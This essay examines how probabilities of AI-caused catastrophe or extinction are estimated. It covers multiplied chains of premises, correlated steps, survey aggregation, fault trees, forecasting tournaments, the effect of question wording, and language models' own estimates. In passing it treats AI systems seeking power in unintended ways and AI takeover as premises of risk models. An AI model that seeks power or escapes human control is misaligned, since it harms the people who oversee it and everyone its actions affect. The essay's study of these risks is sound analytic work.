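Multiplying is correct if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith defined his premises that way, but the definition is hard to follow when estimating the probabilities. If a disaster requires five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.3, the chance of all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

Now suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Every step has a probability of 0.5 in a dangerous world and 0.1 in a safe one, so any single step, considered alone, still has a probability of 0.3. But the chance of all five steps is the average of 0.5⁵ and 0.1⁵, which is 1.6%, more than six times the 0.24% given by 0.3⁵. The chance is higher because each step that happens is evidence that the world is dangerous, so it makes the next step more likely.

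| Step | Probability considered alone | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 43% |
| 3 | 30% | 48% |
| 4 | 30% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 30% | 49.9% |
| All five | 0.24% | 1.6% |

The rating agencies' models failed in the same way when many mortgages defaulted together. In Carlsmith's chain, the hidden factor might be how well engineers can predict their systems' behaviour. If they predict it badly, the third, fourth and fifth premises all become more likely. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. A trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into acting, which would make the next step less likely than it seemed beforehand.

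An estimator's general optimism or pessimism affects every step. If all six of Carlsmith's probabilities were ten percentage points too low, the correct product would be about 13% (with the last premise capped at 100%). If all were ten points too high, it would be under 2%. These results differ by a factor of about eight, even though a ten-point error would hardly matter in a single estimate.

The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. A government that used obedient AI systems to seize permanent power would fall outside the chain, because the third and fourth premises require the systems to seek power in unintended ways. If the chain breaks in 95% of cases and other routes lead to catastrophe in 2% of those, they add 1.9 percentage points. Carlsmith thought AI systems might seek power in ways that don't strictly fit his premises, and would have added a point or two for that.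 Rohin Shah, in his Alignment Newsletter summary, calls the 5% a lower bound for this reason. The 5% is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are not too high, and Shah's own figures for the same premises gave 3%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

Yudkowsky calls this kind of underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. The product was about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. A single outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived months of hostile scrutiny has shown that scrutiny does him little harm, so his chance at the next stage should be well above 50%.

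Yudkowsky argues that people make three mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages. When estimating a later stage, they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 1, and they forget routes that skip a stage. Someone can therefore make a claim look improbable by dividing it into more stages.

Carlsmith accepted this danger but replied, in the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that refusing to divide a claim can also mislead by hiding how many things must happen for the claim to be true. A vivid story of an AI takeover can seem likely even if several of its parts are doubtful.

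The opposite error is to list many routes to disaster and add them up. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one disaster. If all ten depend on the same condition, and happen together or not at all, the total is only 5%. Nate Soares, another AI risk researcher, thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as many separate ways to fail. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland similarly thought Carlsmith's framing might bias people towards low estimates, since it focuses on how we avoid a catastrophe rather than how we reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

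Lifland's framing can be biased as well. If safety requires five things to go right, and each has a probability of 0.7, independence gives a 17% chance of safety and an 83% chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that each has a probability of 0.9 in half of possible worlds and 0.5 in the other half. The chance of safety is then 31%. Ignoring this dependence therefore overstates the risk of catastrophe when the list contains steps towards safety, but understates it when the steps lead to disaster.

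A forecaster can check for both errors by estimating the same risk each way. If the results are 0.24% and 83%, at least one list is incomplete or has badly conditioned probabilities. Carlsmith partly did this in an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms.

### Spreading uncertainty through the chain

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that estimates like Carlsmith's are usually too high. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a similar chain, assuming that somebody builds advanced AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The respondents' direct estimates of the total averaged 23.2%.

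Bates then borrowed a method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied those answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can compensate, because a probability can't exceed 1. About half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more.

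The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each of the 5,000 probabilities into odds, multiplies them all, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back. The ordinary mean of the same probabilities was about 9.6%, so the low figure depends heavily on the choice of average. Spreading out the uncertainty can't lower the ordinary mean by itself, because the mean product of independent draws equals the product of their means.

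Defenders of the geometric mean cite two large tests in which it pooled people's forecasts better than the ordinary mean did. Its critics reply that it gives the wrong odds for a bet when the uncertainty is about which kind of world we live in. If half of 200 worlds have a 1% risk of catastrophe and the other half have a 49% risk, about 50 of them will end in catastrophe, so the right probability for someone who doesn't know which world they are in is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

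The critics are right about the all-in probability. Bates presents the products as worlds we might live in, and a person who doesn't know which one is real should use the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is more useful for combining several people's overall judgements before anyone treats them as possible worlds. A single answer of 0% would also make the geometric mean zero, much as no evidence can raise a zero prior (Cromwell's rule). Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% but left 99.9% alone, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than one of 100%.

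The essay's result also depends on its assumption that answers to different steps are independent, which lets it combine answers from different people. Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each step 99%. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random reduces the mean to 2.6%, because it treats a general disagreement about the danger as six unrelated disagreements. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to about 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. These higher figures aren't necessarily better, because the respondents' consistency may come partly from shared bias rather than insight.

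### Formal risk models

Engineers have more systematic ways of handling such chains, and Touzet and colleagues proposed adapting them to AI. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. The analyst uses an AND gate where several causes must all occur, and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the causes already counted. An OR gate covers cases where any one cause is enough, and gives the probability that at least one occurs. A tree with both kinds of gate can represent Carlsmith's chain alongside its alternatives. An event tree works forwards from a first event, such as the release of a dangerous system, and branches according to whether each safeguard holds.

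Touzet and colleagues suggest giving each branch a range of probabilities and sampling from those ranges thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. They criticise published estimates for neglecting dependence between events. For example, a hacker who fails a hundred times learns from those failures before trying again, so a model that treats all the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed understates the risk of an eventual break-in.

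In 1996, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, whom they cite, distinguished six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty:

| Level | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists |
| 1 | The worst case |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound |
| 3 | A best estimate |
| 4 | One probability distribution over outcomes, with uncertainty about the model averaged in |
| 5 | Several distributions, showing how far models or experts disagree |

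Carlsmith's 5% is close to level 3. Bates's simulation moves towards level 5, but it shows disagreement only about the numbers in one chain, not about whether the chain has the right steps. Someone making a single bet needs only the level 4 average, but the extra detail at level 5 shows what is worth investigating. In Bates's survey, the most informative question was whether people could stop a system that had begun to seek power.

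*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two recent proposals. The first starts with an estimate of how often something like a cyberattack succeeds without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI system's test results should raise the probability of each step, and a simulation turns their answers into a range for the annual damage. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. In the five-step example, the kind of world would be one extra event with arrows to all five steps.

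Such networks can require a lot of information, with up to 1,024 separate probabilities for an event with ten yes-or-no causes. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to attacks. Most current models instead assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45, so adding detail to a model can make its result less reliable.

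The workshop's other open problems are about interpreting the results. Modellers can cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first, but a regulator can't use it to show that a risk is below a limit. Some modellers have used language models in place of experts, which is circular when the risk comes from language models.

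Jackson and colleagues favour keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging their results, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do. Weather forecasters can weight each model by its past success, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Different models may still produce the same ranking of safeguards even when their estimates of the risk differ, and that consistency is useful if the models don't all share the same mistake.

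No one can validate a complete model against catastrophes that haven't happened. The workshop report recommends testing parts of the model, for example with experiments that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. These experiments can correct the probability of a single step, but they show whether steps depend on each other only if researchers test the steps together. In the five-step example, an analyst could measure every step separately, correctly find 30% each time, and still get an overall probability less than a sixth of the true one.

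## Forecasts of AI extinction: why the numbers differ so widely

Researchers can ask many people for the overall probability of a catastrophe and let them argue about it, instead of dividing the catastrophe into steps. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute recruited experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants first gave their forecasts in private and then discussed them on an online platform. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid cash prizes to the winners.

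The discussion changed few minds. The table gives the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in a podcast interview that the experts may have become less worried because others persuaded them or because of the news at the time (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Some debates made no progress. In one, an expert relied on a book by Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on collider risks, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

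Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this lack of movement puzzling if participants were updating by Bayes' theorem. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and faced little risk of being embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits that explanation.

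Estimates also varied widely within each group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. AI experts' answers for a shorter period, the following five years, ranged even more widely, from one in 100 billion to one in ten, as the blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

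The institute then brought together 22 people with more sharply opposed views. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. Learning the answer to even the most informative question they found about events before 2030 would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

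Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group was about timing. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. Their risk forecasts for this century differed 250-fold, but over the next thousand years the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of AI disasters, including the loss of half the population, and the worried group gave 40%.

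### Asking for "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

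| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI. At least one of the two answers must therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude, but the experiment can't show which. As titotal points out, most percentages in everyday life lie between 1 and 100, so asking for a percentage may raise answers, while the examples of lightning and lotteries may lower them. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is also unclear which change mattered more.

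When the researchers later removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. These people probably meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. The same may be true of people who answer in percentages. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

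As of September 2024, nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. The effect on both groups should be smaller, because experts have usually thought about the question before and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If the experts' estimate fell by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 3% would become one in 20,000.

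Researchers can at least test which format works better on questions with known answers, such as how likely an American is to die from a bee sting. Karger describes early results from one such project, where some formats produced more accurate answers than others. These tests can show how to ask about rare events in general, but people who estimate known risks accurately may still be wrong about AI.

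People can also overestimate small risks because they are trying to be modest. In titotal's example, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so Ed's answer is 700 times too high.

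### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

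| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

All four likelihood ratios in the last column favour the experts. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 65. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally would then favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1.

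But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they were not independent. Suppose both groups had imagined only two futures, one with fast progress and all four outcomes, and one with slow progress and none of them. If the superforecasters gave fast progress a 10% chance and the experts gave it 25%, the four outcomes together favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1. A reader who began at even odds should then be 71% confident in the experts' view, not 98%. The right figure probably lies between the two, but the published averages don't show where.

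The experts' advantage also didn't extend to every technology. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and again the experts missed by more. These were experts on other subjects, but one possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field and that AI happened to be the field where they were right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

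The institute found no clear link between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on extinction, and the most accurate quarter didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates than the rest. This is weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant, because the participants were similar in accuracy and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. Karger had warned in the interview that people who expect a flat line and people who expect a steep climb make similar forecasts near the start of an exponential curve, so early results can't show which group is right.

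According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 when told to assume that advanced AI arrives by 2070, which would raise it from 0.38% to at least 1.5%. Expecting AI too late could therefore explain much of the gap between their original estimate and the experts' 3%, although the experts might also have raised their estimate under the same assumption.

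### Forecasts that were still too slow

Later forecasts of AI progress erred in the same direction. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts did somewhat better, but company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own misses show how large the errors were. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more than most forecasters expected, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries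 a million-dollar prize. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected such a result in about 2054.

Todd attributes some of these errors to uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast the midpoint between the two trends. This is a reasonable way to allow for doubt about a model, but it guarantees a miss whichever trend continues. Because these forecasts share that choice, they all miss in the same direction, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to many separate ones.

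AI forecasters make this mistake too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Yet in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Both groups made the same error, so their agreement did not protect against it.

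None of this directly tests a forecast of extinction. Someone who accepts Todd's scores should expect powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for it. But the scores don't show how likely such AI is to kill everyone once it exists, and company leaders who were nearly right about the speed of progress have no comparable record of predicting its dangers.

### What 241 language models answered

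*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Kauk asked each model five times for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, then compared the averages with the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
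|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and both extremes violate Cromwell's rule. The question is broader than the tournament's because it sets no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but have no power. The models' 10% therefore doesn't contradict the superforecasters' 0.38%.

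The models' agreement is not strong evidence for a figure near 10%, because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including published surveys of experts. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Developers also train their models in similar ways to give acceptable answers.

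A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have correlation r. Their average is then as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent number is fewer than ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. The spread of the answers doesn't reveal r, because an error that all the models share moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The models released from 5 March 2026 onwards agreed even more closely than the earlier ones, which could mean that they are more accurate or just that they have more training data in common.

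More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with about 13% for the most expensive and 7% for the cheapest. Kauk suggests that these models might have better information about their own abilities, but says the data don't show this. A better test would be to train models on data without any published estimates and see whether they still answer 10%.

### Should governments use these numbers?

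Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, whereas AI risk depends on future technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record on comparable questions.

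Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no one can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, because they doubt that a long enough record of forecasts could exist. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

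That conclusion is too strong. In their calculation, the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions obscure the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough to detect it under the logarithmic score. If all the questions concern events with a probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% was probably too high. A tournament about rare events could therefore reveal exaggerated probabilities. It would not answer their first objection, though, because skill at forecasting rare accidents might not carry over to AI.

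Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why forecasts of AI extinction may be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may raise forecasts further. A forecaster who considers one in a million, one in 10,000 and 3% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 1%, which is a hundred times the middle value. The mean is the forecaster's overall probability, so it is the right figure for a decision and reporting it is not a bias, though Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what the forecaster believes.

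They accept that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set this aside because the people calling for restrictions on AI have the burden of proof. Yet they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and nobody can check that forecast against a record either.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. A government that calls a risk "negligible" has still made a forecast, but a vaguer one that readers will interpret differently. Numbers also show how opinions change as evidence arrives and what evidence would change them.

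Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million, gives a severe AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and says that such an attack would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because the probability of an attack followed by extinction would be 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total. A sceptic who said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and a cyberattack "worrying" would never have noticed the contradiction.

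These benefits don't require anyone to act on the total. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. For extinction, they recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

How much the disagreement matters depends on which figures are in dispute. With a world population of about eight billion, the superforecasters' 0.38% means 30 million expected deaths and the experts' 3% means 240 million. A measure that clearly reduced the risk at moderate cost would be worthwhile on either figure. If the probability were one in 30 million, there would be about 270 expected deaths, and few expensive measures would be worthwhile. A government also needs to know how much a measure would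 lower the risk, which it can't learn from an estimate of the total risk.

### Testing very low and very high estimates

The total-probability formula can test extreme estimates, whether high or low. Someone who accepts the public's estimate of one in 30 million but gives even a 1% chance that the experts' estimate of 3% is right should raise their own estimate to at least 0.03%, about 9,000 times as high. To stay at one in 30 million, they would have to put the chance that the experts are right below about one in 900,000. Nobody has a theory of AI, or a record of forecasts about it, that could justify such confidence.

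Extrapolating from past deaths doesn't give a reliable estimate of extinction risk either. Researchers have fitted a curve to the death tolls of about 13,000 terrorist attacks, and titotal extended it to the whole human population, which gave a three in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude of death tolls, and the extension covers seven more. If the curve bent down even slightly, the probability would be a thousand times lower, and new weapons could make it much higher. AI has caused too few deaths for even this kind of calculation.

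In 2022 the superforecasters also gave a very low short-term estimate, a one-in-a-million chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. They gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI existed. If extinction requires such AI, these figures imply that the chance of extinction by 2030 is at most about one in 10,000 even if it arrives. That might be reasonable, since little time would be left for a catastrophe. But the 1% now looks far too low. Changing it to 50% and leaving everything else the same raises the risk to one in 20,000, so misjudging the pace of technology would have made the original estimate 50 times too low.

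Very high estimates need the same scrutiny. The AI risk researcher Nate Soares believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Suppose someone puts the probability of that at 99% if such AI is built, but thinks survival would be 50% likely if their argument were flawed. Then the chance of a flaw can't be above 2%. Forecasters have often misjudged existing AI systems, so that is a bold claim about systems nobody has built yet. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, the probability of extinction can't be above 90%. An unconditional forecast would have to be lower still, because governments might prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI.

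A 99% probability of extinction needs much less support than a probability of one in 30 million, since it corresponds to odds of only 99 to 1. Correcting the forecast from 99% to 90% raises the chance of survival tenfold, from 1% to 10%, even though 90% is still an emergency. The correction matters to anyone considering a desperate measure that could itself destroy humanity, because the measure would put a tenfold greater chance of survival at risk.
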